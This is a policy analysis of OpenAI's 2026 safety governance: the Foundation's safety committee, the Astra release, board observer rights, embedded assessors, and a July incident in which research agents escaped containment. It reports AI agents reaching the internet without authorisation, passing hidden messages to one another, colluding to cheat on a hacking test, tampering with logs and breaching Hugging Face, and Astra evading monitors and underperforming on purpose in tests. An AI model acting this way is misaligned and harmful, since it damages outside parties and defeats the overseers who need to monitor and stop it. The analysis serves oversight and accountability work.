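OpenAI relied partly on training Astra to refuse requests from criminals. In jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other software to catch some of what the model fails to refuse. The company withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from the public, offering them first to a small group of testers and later to more people working on defense. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined to give a date for the general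 release. The general release came two days later, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

To guard against unauthorized actions, OpenAI relied on training and automatic monitoring. It set up decoy targets to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model's safety, that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

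OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra had more control over what it wrote. It could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions.

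OpenAI released a model with a new level of hacking ability while one of its main safeguards had become less dependable, because it judged that better training and the other protections made up for this. That judgment may well have been right, but a careful director might have disagreed with management, and the committee could have insisted on a longer delay even though the company had found that its own policy permitted release.

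The committee's role is unknown. OpenAI did not mention it in the posts of 18 August, 1 September or 3 September, where the company attributed its conclusions to an unspecified "we". TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra down. Under the procedure OpenAI described in 2024, a release this large should have gone to the committee, and it probably did. But the committee could have required the limits on cyber functions, accepted them as a proposal from management, or learned of them late. OpenAI wrote its launch posts mainly for users and security specialists, so the committee's absence from them is only weak evidence that it played no part.

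Christiano, now the committee member with the most experience of alignment research, announced his appointment on 9 September, so he presumably had no say in the release, though he may have had a say in later products. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card covering Dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. The committee could treat Dots as a separate release, even though Astra was already on the market. An agent that works for days without supervision can do damage that the same model could not do in a short chat.

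### The power in OpenAI's published frameworks

OpenAI's employees follow the Preparedness Framework when they prepare a launch, but OpenAI has not updated its text to match the settlement. The April 2025 version refers to "our Board's Safety and Security Committee", wording from when OpenAI had one board. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the framework does not reflect the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment. OpenAI promised in the framework to review it at least once a year.

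OpenAI had also planned to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so it had not specified what safeguards such a model would need. Astra reached that level before the update. When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient under the framework, it was therefore applying a general requirement to reduce the risk, with no published list of Critical-level safeguards to check them against. This presumably made the committee's job harder, because its members could question the company's reasoning but could not check the result against a standard the company had set before it wanted to launch.

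OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and said it would "evolve" the document. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI has since published pieces of what a new version might contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error, and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards from research through to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework, so the power to halt a release still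 rests on the settlement and on documents that remain private.

OpenAI published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain called the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and listed several differences.

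| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches Critical | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | No equivalent assignment |
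| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The new Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three fields in the Preparedness Framework, though it is narrower in other respects. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, but it can rewrite the stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework. Critics had already accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety laws earlier in the year when it released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, so the company had a practical reason to keep its legally binding promises modest.

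The committee's power doesn't depend on which of the two policies the company follows. In paragraph 11 the parties referred to "the applicable risk thresholds" without naming a document, so the committee could refuse a model that satisfied both policies. But if the company came to rely only on the weaker policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, its staff would have fewer occasions to find that a model had crossed a threshold, and the committee would receive fewer warnings that a release needed closer review.

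## The chair's observer seat, and the committee's information and staff

The committee can stop a risky release only if it knows about the risk, and most of the evidence about OpenAI's models is inside the company. Under the settlement, the committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings without being one of its directors, and the Foundation can call on the company's staff and technology. These rights are less useful if managers report selectively, or if the committee's part-time directors have nobody to help them check what managers report.

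### Paragraph 10 of the California memorandum

Paragraph 10 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the committee's chair to be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The rule applies to Zico Kolter and any later chair, so the Foundation could not appoint Bret Taylor, for example, unless he first left the company's board.

The chair has "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings" (the PBC is the company). Attending committee meetings could matter as much as attending those of the full board. The company promised in paragraph 16 to set up an audit and risk committee, which might well discuss a security failure before the other directors hear of it.

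The chair also receives all information that the company regularly shares with its board. He receives anything else the company sends the board only when it relates to the safety and security of AI or AGI. A one-off memo about a commercial deal might therefore not reach him, even if the company was promising a customer a new model by a date that left little time for testing. He could still attend the meeting where the directors discussed the deal.

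The wording also leaves smaller gaps in the chair's access. A message to one or two directors, or a paper sent only to a committee, is arguably not "shared with the PBC Board". The directors can also act by written consent, without a meeting for the chair to attend. He would have a right to any safety papers behind such a decision, but the parties set no deadline for sending them.

Companies often ask observers to leave while counsel gives advice, because the company can lose attorney-client privilege, the right to keep that advice out of court, if an outsider is present. Paragraph 10 has no exception for legal advice, but after a serious incident, with lawsuits likely, the company's lawyers might still want Kolter to leave. He could reply that he has "full" rights to attend "all" meetings, and that the Foundation and the company share a legal interest that protects the privilege.

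### No vote, and no duties to the company

A board observer listens to meetings and reads the board's papers. Most boards also let observers ask questions and join the discussion, although the memorandum does not mention speaking. An observer cannot vote and does not count toward the quorum.

The observer seat does not by itself give Kolter a director's duties to the company. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), investors sued two non-voting board observers over misleading documents for a stock offering. They sued under a statute that makes directors, and people who perform similar functions, liable for such documents. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the observers did not perform similar functions. They had no vote, their loyalty was to the investment firm selling the shares, and the stockholders could not vote them out.

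Kolter's position is much the same. He has no vote, his loyalty lies with the Foundation, and the Foundation's board can replace him as chair. *Obasi* concerned federal securities law, not Delaware fiduciary duties, so it does not settle whether he owes those duties to the company. But Delaware generally places them on directors, officers and controlling stockholders, and an observer is none of these. Kolter may owe the company confidentiality if he has signed an agreement requiring it.

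When the chair observes the company's board meetings, he still has a director's duties to the Foundation and its mission. If he heard that a launch was going ahead despite a serious risk, concern for the company's investors would hardly justify keeping it to himself. A person who sits on both boards, by contrast, might have to consider which duty applied.

Kolter's lack of a vote matters less because the committee has its own power to halt a release. A company director worried about a launch has to persuade a majority of the board, while Kolter can take his concern to the committee. The observer seat is useful mainly for the information he gets there.

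Directors have one advantage over Kolter in getting information. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets them inspect the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, while Kolter can insist only on what the company shares with its board. The other committee members, except Paul Christiano, who is also an observer at the company, are company directors and could demand the records themselves.

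### Information that never reaches the company's board

The larger gap in paragraph 10 is that the chair's right covers only what the company's board receives. Suppose engineers find that a model under test has reached the internet, close the hole and record it as a routine bug. If no executive tells the company's board, paragraph 10 gives Kolter no right to hear about it. He would know no less than the company's directors, but the committee is supposed to know more about safety than they do.

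Delaware law puts some pressure on OpenAI's directors to ask about safety problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for learning about food safety. Safety is at least as central to OpenAI's business, so its directors need to make a good-faith effort to ensure that they receive safety reports. But courts rarely hold directors liable on this ground, and a reporting system would probably meet the standard even if managers left out problems they considered minor.

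The committee has other sources of information, including the briefings and regular reports that OpenAI promised it in 2024.

| Source | What the committee can learn | Who controls the information |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's observer seat | The company board's papers and discussions | Managers, who prepare most of the papers |
| Release briefings | Results of safety evaluations for major releases | Company leaders |
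| Regular reports | Technical assessments of current and future models, and monitoring after release | Company staff |
| The committee's own questions | Data on whatever it asks about | The committee, as long as it knows what to ask |
| Support and Services Agreement | Research, access to models, and employees' time | The Foundation's board, if the two entities disagree |

The reports on future models could be the most useful of these, because the committee might learn from them about a problem months before a launch. But the committee still depends on employees to recognize a problem and write it down. And since it reviews decisions that the company's leaders have already made, it is likely to hear the case for each decision from those leaders.

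Employees who disagree with a decision can raise the matter. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI promises protection from retaliation to staff who do so in good faith, and expects managers to pass issues on promptly through the proper channels. Their concerns could reveal problems that never appear in a formal report. But a manager who receives a complaint may also be responsible for the project it concerns, so the committee would benefit most from a channel that bypassed managers.

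OpenAI has not said what it had told the committee by the time its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is unknown whether any of these channels worked before the attack.

### Part-time directors and a grantmaking staff

None of the committee's members works for it full time. A director who reads 200 pages before a meeting can notice a weak argument, but will rarely have time to rerun a test or read the logs behind a summary.

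In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. The senior people it announced run grant programs. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads life sciences and curing diseases. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September, and the group thought this was probably weakening the Foundation's oversight.

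The committee could still have outside lawyers, consultants or company employees assigned to it without any public announcement. But if it lacks staff, money is not the reason. The Foundation said in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost 2% of that.

Another reason may be that OpenAI's leaders do not see technical safety work as the Foundation's job, as Bret Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* suggests. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and "not a research organization", whereas the company "ensures safety".

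Not For Private Gain objected that Taylor's account ignored the Foundation's commitments under the settlement. That is a little harsh, because he was answering a question about research staff, and the company does build the safeguards and run the tests. Even so, Taylor chairs both boards, and his description of the Foundation left out its duty to check the company's work. If the Foundation's directors generally think of it as a grantmaker, they may never see a need for staff to do that checking.

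### The Support and Services Agreement

The settlement entitles the Foundation to use the company's technical staff, so it does not have to hire a large one of its own. In paragraph 13 of the memorandum, OpenAI promised that the Foundation and the company would sign a Support and Services Agreement. Under that agreement, the company must provide, free of charge, the services and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires to support its mission, including employees, advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and the tools for using them. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

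As written, this is a strong right. The Foundation could ask the company to assign ten evaluation engineers to the committee, give them access to unreleased models and let them repeat the company's tests. The company could object that it needed the engineers elsewhere, but the Foundation's board would make the final decision. The Foundation could also use the agreement to learn things that managers had not reported, since "advanced research" seems to include work that the company's board has never seen.

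The committee cannot use this right on its own, however. Paragraph 13 does not mention the right, and the full Foundation board decides any dispute. Most of the board's members are also directors of the company that would have to give up the engineers. The arrangements for sharing research and intellectual property must also preserve their value, and the company could cite that requirement to limit what it hands over.

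The company's duty also depends on the Foundation asking. Paragraph 13 sets no minimum number of staff and places the duty to supply them on the company, so the *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it claims that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this provision because the Foundation appeared to have too few resources. But if the Foundation has never asked for oversight staff, the company has not broken its promise by sending none, and the fault lies with the Foundation's board. Outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation has asked, because neither the agreement nor any record of requests is public.

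### The case for relying on company staff

OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving the technical work to the company. Its employees have followed a model through months of training, and they know which test results are trustworthy and where a safeguard is likely to fail. A separate team at the Foundation would need access to the same secret systems, which would give thieves another way to reach them. The Foundation would also have to recruit from the few people who can do this work, perhaps taking them from the teams that make the models safer.

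Boards normally rely on company staff for information. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from a corporation's officers, employees and expert advisers, since directors are not expected to check everything themselves. An airline's directors, for example, are not expected to inspect the engines. The two attorneys general also accepted a settlement under which the Foundation would draw on company staff.

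This arrangement is weak because the committee has to judge the work of the people who inform it. An engineer on loan would presumably return to the company, where managers decide on pay and promotion, and might hesitate to tell the committee that those managers had missed something. The engineer could also share colleagues' honest mistakes, having designed the tests with them.

US law addresses a similar problem in company accounts. A listed company's finance department prepares the figures, but the outside auditor answers to a committee of independent directors, which can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. If OpenAI goes public, its audit committee will have these rights, but the Safety and Security Committee will not gain them from the listing because it belongs to the Foundation. The memorandum provides for nothing comparable. The Foundation's board could adopt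 the same arrangement for the committee by resolution and give it a small staff of its own to direct the borrowed engineers and check their conclusions.

### The embedded assessors

The committee may in future receive technical advice from people who do not work for OpenAI. On 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations whose staff would examine the company's models from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

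Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the committee's role. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the committee and, if that isn't enough, raise its concerns with the committee directly.

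When Transluce asks for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the terms do not require the company to follow the committee's view. But executives would find it awkward to refuse a request the committee supported, because they need the committee's approval for their next release.

The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. The public will see less, because OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The pilot includes at least one such model, so the committee may learn about risks in it that the public will not hear about. This arrangement improves on paragraph 10 because the findings do not have to pass through the company's managers or its board. Because the pilot lasts six weeks, the findings are unlikely to arrive before mid-January 2027.

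These are Transluce's terms, and the committee may not have the same role in the other three assessments, though those could be at least as valuable to it. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Even an honest manager could not report those missed failures to the committee, because the company would not know about them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

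Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

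The restriction on conversations is probably the most serious for the committee. An assessor can find a flaw in a test by studying the data, but may need an employee to tell them that a team knew about the flaw and launched anyway. The committee could speak to employees itself if they were willing to talk.

In October 2026, the three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, including Korbak, wrote to the committee that how OpenAI had handled their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that are harder to monitor, and urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for limiting outside auditors' access.

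## Oversight of training and internal testing

The committee's power is clearest when the company wants to release a model, but a model can do harm earlier, during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier and had twice let the work continue. The incident is therefore the best available test of whether the committee's oversight covers risks that arise before a release.

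On paper, the committee's authority covers training and internal testing at least partly. It may review safety practices in "model development", but it is less clear whether the company needs its approval to start or resume a test.

### Why a release review would have missed the risk

OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the attack only for research and never planned to release it, so this experimental model would never have come to the committee for a final review. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part, but without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to the commercial version. Anyone who reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol for release would have judged a safer version than the one in the test.

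OpenAI removed the safeguards for ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, because a model that refuses to try will look less capable than it is. OpenAI uses such results to decide what protection a model needs before release, so the committee's release reviews depend partly on tests that are risky to run.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, so it probably did not require them for the research model. OpenAI described that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High.

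### The warnings from May to July

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the agents' unusual communication back to 12 May. During a training run, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) lacked a file it needed and left a request for it on an internal server that supplied software to the training and testing systems. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but others found such notes and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet from systems OpenAI had intended to keep offline. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

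Unauthorized internet access during training is a failure of a safety practice in model development, so the committee could have stepped in before the company began more runs and asked how widespread the problem was. OpenAI has not said which team discovered the access or whom that team told, and there is no record that the committee heard about it.

The next warning came on Saturday, 27 June, when a security tool detected suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

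Nobody could expect part-time directors to make that decision over a weekend, but they could have required the company beforehand to have a rule about when staff must stop a test. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on when to raise an alarm, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has not reported telling the committee about the 27 June alert.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, staff investigating the failure found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and told the software's developer about the flaw. On 7 July the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

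That restart is the strongest case for involving the committee, because the company had already interrupted the work, knew of a serious compromise, and had to decide on what terms to continue. The committee could have asked OpenAI to delay the restart, or to monitor the agents' reasoning as a condition of restarting. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone consulted or informed the committee.

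OpenAI had repaired the known flaw but did not yet understand what the agents' behavior meant for its ability to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, on 27 June, and another team had noticed it in May. Information that had not reached these leaders was unlikely to reach the Foundation's directors, even with Kolter's right to the company's board papers. But the leaders did know about the compromised server and could have told the committee about it.

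### The breach and its discovery

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. They searched for answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and private data. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 agents took part in the attack and carried out more than 17,000 individual actions.

OpenAI did not recognize the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found evidence linking the company's agents to the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

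The committee could not have intervened during the attack, because nobody at the company appears to have known about it at the time. The committee's first publicly reported role was in a review that OpenAI (2026) announced in its 21 July disclosure, to be carried out with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI did not explain when the committee had learned of the attack or whether it already knew about the earlier warnings. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed and what the committee had done in response.

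### Who investigated

Company staff ran the main investigation with help from outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm. The teams reported regularly to "executive leadership". Near the end of its technical report, OpenAI said the investigation and repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes", and described the general roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. It did not mention any question the committee had asked or change it had required. OpenAI did not mention the committee in the shorter post it published the same day.

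This makes it hard to tell how much independent oversight took place. The company itself made some of the decisions under investigation, including the restart on 7 July, so a committee outside management had an obvious role. Boards in that position often hire their own lawyers. OpenAI has not reported that the committee did so, though it could have hired them privately.

OpenAI also brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents. They spent a total of six days at the company before publishing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, apart from exceptions they identified, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

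In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorized channel. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and had then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their answers. They had also tried to tamper with logs.

METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as within scope. That excluded the discovery in May, the decision of 27 June and the response to the server failure. The restart fell on the first day of the period, but METR and Redwood were studying how the models behaved and did not set out to establish which managers knew what or whether they told the committee.

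OpenAI described the earlier warnings slightly differently in its two publications of 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have", which is the clearer admission. Those missed warnings became the main story in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The pauses and the August restart

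Between July and October, OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different reasons, and some of the pauses overlapped. The dates below come from OpenAI's posts and, for the last pause, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym tests | From 19 July, and still disabled on 26 August | The Hugging Face attack |
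| The research model behind the attack | Training and use stopped on 25 July | The attack |
| Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | For two weeks after the attack | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | To put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
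| Training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |

According to Fortune (2026), the first news of OpenAI pausing parts of its AI development for safety reasons came in August. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Both statements can be true if the Hugging Face attack caused the pause and OpenAI had wider reasons for the safeguards it then built.

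The reason for each pause helps show who was in charge. The Astra pause followed from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI cited no comparable rule for the two-week pause after the attack, which suggests that someone made the decision to pause.

OpenAI has not said who decided on the pauses. In its posts of 7, 18 and 26 August, it presented them as company decisions and did not credit the committee with any of them. The committee might still have insisted on a pause in private, or approved one that managers proposed. But by late July OpenAI was citing the committee's oversight in its public statements, so it would have had some reason to mention a safety pause that the committee had ordered.

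On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run two days later, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI said that the new requirements were in place, but did not say who had checked this or whether the committee had agreed.

The company was much better prepared on 28 August than it had been on 7 July. By August, it had isolated its riskier work more strictly and required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. On both dates, however, the company decided to resume work after models had escaped control, and there is no public evidence that the committee approved either decision.

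### New rules for models inside the company

By August, OpenAI had also changed how staff should respond to the most serious alerts from its monitors. The company expects the staff on duty to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the responders had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, that judgment would not be enough to continue if the monitors had classed the alert as most serious.

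*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI was also introducing a process for employees to report safety problems internally. Employees had noticed the trouble in May, but the right people did not learn of it, so the process could help the committee if reports reach it rather than stopping with managers.

On 18 November, OpenAI published broader rules for models that are in research, used by its employees or released. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access. If one gets online anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

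The review before employees start using a model could be particularly valuable to the committee because it gives the committee a fixed point at which to intervene, well before release. EconoTimes did not report any role for the committee in that review. It reported that employees can propose incidents for public disclosure and that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. By that account, people within the company decide whether to tell the public about an internal failure.

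The rules also leave a gap at the start. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was still in the first stage, so a review before the second stage would not have covered it. The safety documents that OpenAI proposed on 28 September for major training runs would come earlier. If OpenAI adopts that proposal and sends the documents to the committee, its members could question something specific before a dangerous model exists.

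### Could earlier oversight have prevented the attack?

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's employees were making safety decisions throughout the incident. They had to decide how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, what to do when agents tried to escape and how soon to resume. A release review would have come too late to affect any of these decisions. The group believes the Foundation must ultimately answer for how OpenAI handled them, though the group does not know whether the committee took part.

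California's attorney general took a harsher view in November, when his office sued both the Foundation and the company. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents. In *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Katz (2026) reported the state's claim that agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

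OpenAI has defended itself partly by saying the problem was new, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident was "unprecedented". OpenAI disclosed its role the day after finding the connection and published a detailed report five weeks later. It also accepted delays to its most important work. US Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs he had requested. But the company did publish dates and decisions that embarrassed it, and critics have relied heavily on them.

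The attack was novel, so OpenAI can fairly argue that it should not have been expected to predict every step. That argument is weaker for the restart on 7 July, because staff had by then seen unauthorized internet access, messages between agents and a compromised server. No single group seems to have put these facts together, and a committee with the right to demand a full account might have done so.

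The committee might also have found a simpler problem, which was that OpenAI did not monitor the reasoning of models in the tests that led to the attack, although it already did so in many training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Even so, a director could have asked for a list of unmonitored tests without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

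If the committee had to approve every cybersecurity test, the company would test less often or learn about dangerous capabilities later. The committee could more realistically approve the general rules for testing and require the company to consult it before resuming work after a serious escape.

The pause that began on 20 September is the best evidence that management has learned to act earlier on its own. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. A similar discovery in late May did not lead to a comparable pause.

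## The rule that company directors consider only the mission on safety

Pausing work or delaying a launch costs money, and a company's directors normally have to take that into account. Under section 365(a) of Delaware's public benefit corporation law, directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation makes an exception for safety and security issues, on which the directors may consider only the mission.

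The default gives directors wide discretion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) found nothing in the statute or Delaware case law on how to weigh the three interests. By its account, a board could give returns a third of the weight, or only 20%. Under section 365(b), a director's balancing decision is lawful if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

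This freedom worried critics before the deal. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warned that even directors chosen by the nonprofit could put profit ahead of purpose. A May letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), co-signed by the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, explained that the power to dismiss those directors would not solve the problem, because their replacements would have the same duty to balance and might reach the same decision.

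The letter asked for a certificate that put the mission first in every decision. The operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm had done this by giving the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The final certificate gives the mission this priority only on safety and security.

### The wording of the rule

Under Article III of the certificate, which Fried and Reiter quote, the board "must solely consider the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" and must disregard investors' financial interests "or any other interest". According to paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the rule also covers how the board handles anything the committee does or decides. If the committee demands a delay, the directors therefore can't resist it on the ground that investors would lose money.

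The words "any other interest" exclude more than profit. Under the default rule, directors also consider the interests of employees, customers and business partners. On a safety issue, directors may consider those people only as part of the humanity that the mission is meant to benefit. For example, a partner that has built a product around OpenAI's launch date has no separate claim.

The certificate also provides that directors who follow the rule fulfill their fiduciary duties, and that neither they nor the company's officers have "any liability whatsoever" for complying or "facilitating compliance". The phrase "facilitating compliance" should cover an executive who carries out a halt that the committee has ordered.

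When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accused the directors of violating their duties and said they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. In a similar argument over a safety issue today, a company director could cite this rule in the certificate.

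The rule gives directors only modest extra protection in court, because Article VIII of the certificate already shields them from paying damages for a bad balancing decision unless they had a personal conflict of interest. The rule probably helps more in the boardroom, where a director who wants a delay no longer has to show that investors will benefit from it.

The company cannot drop the rule on its own, because any amendment to Article III needs the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission. It is less clear that the Foundation would have to give notice if the company kept the mission and deleted only this rule, though the deletion would contradict paragraph 8.

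### Why Delaware law permits it

The memorandum describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a). That section, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, lets a certificate of incorporation depart from the usual rule that the board runs the company. A certificate can even give some of the board's powers to other people, so it should also be able to leave a power with the board and limit the grounds on which the board uses it. In *Moelis*, the court objected to limits on the board that were in a contract rather than the certificate, a problem OpenAI's rule avoids.

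A stockholder could argue that a certificate which forbids directors to consider returns conflicts with section 365(a), which requires the directors of a PBC to balance all three interests and makes no exception for certificates that provide otherwise. Under section 361, the special requirements for PBCs prevail over the general ones.

OpenAI's lawyers seem to have anticipated this. The rule begins with the words "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors", so it can be read as the result of weighing the three interests on safety issues and giving the mission all the weight. No court has ruled on this argument. But even if a court rejected it, a director who had chosen safety over profit would probably win under section 365(b), since a reasonable person could approve of that choice.

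### A two-month delay that costs $2 billion

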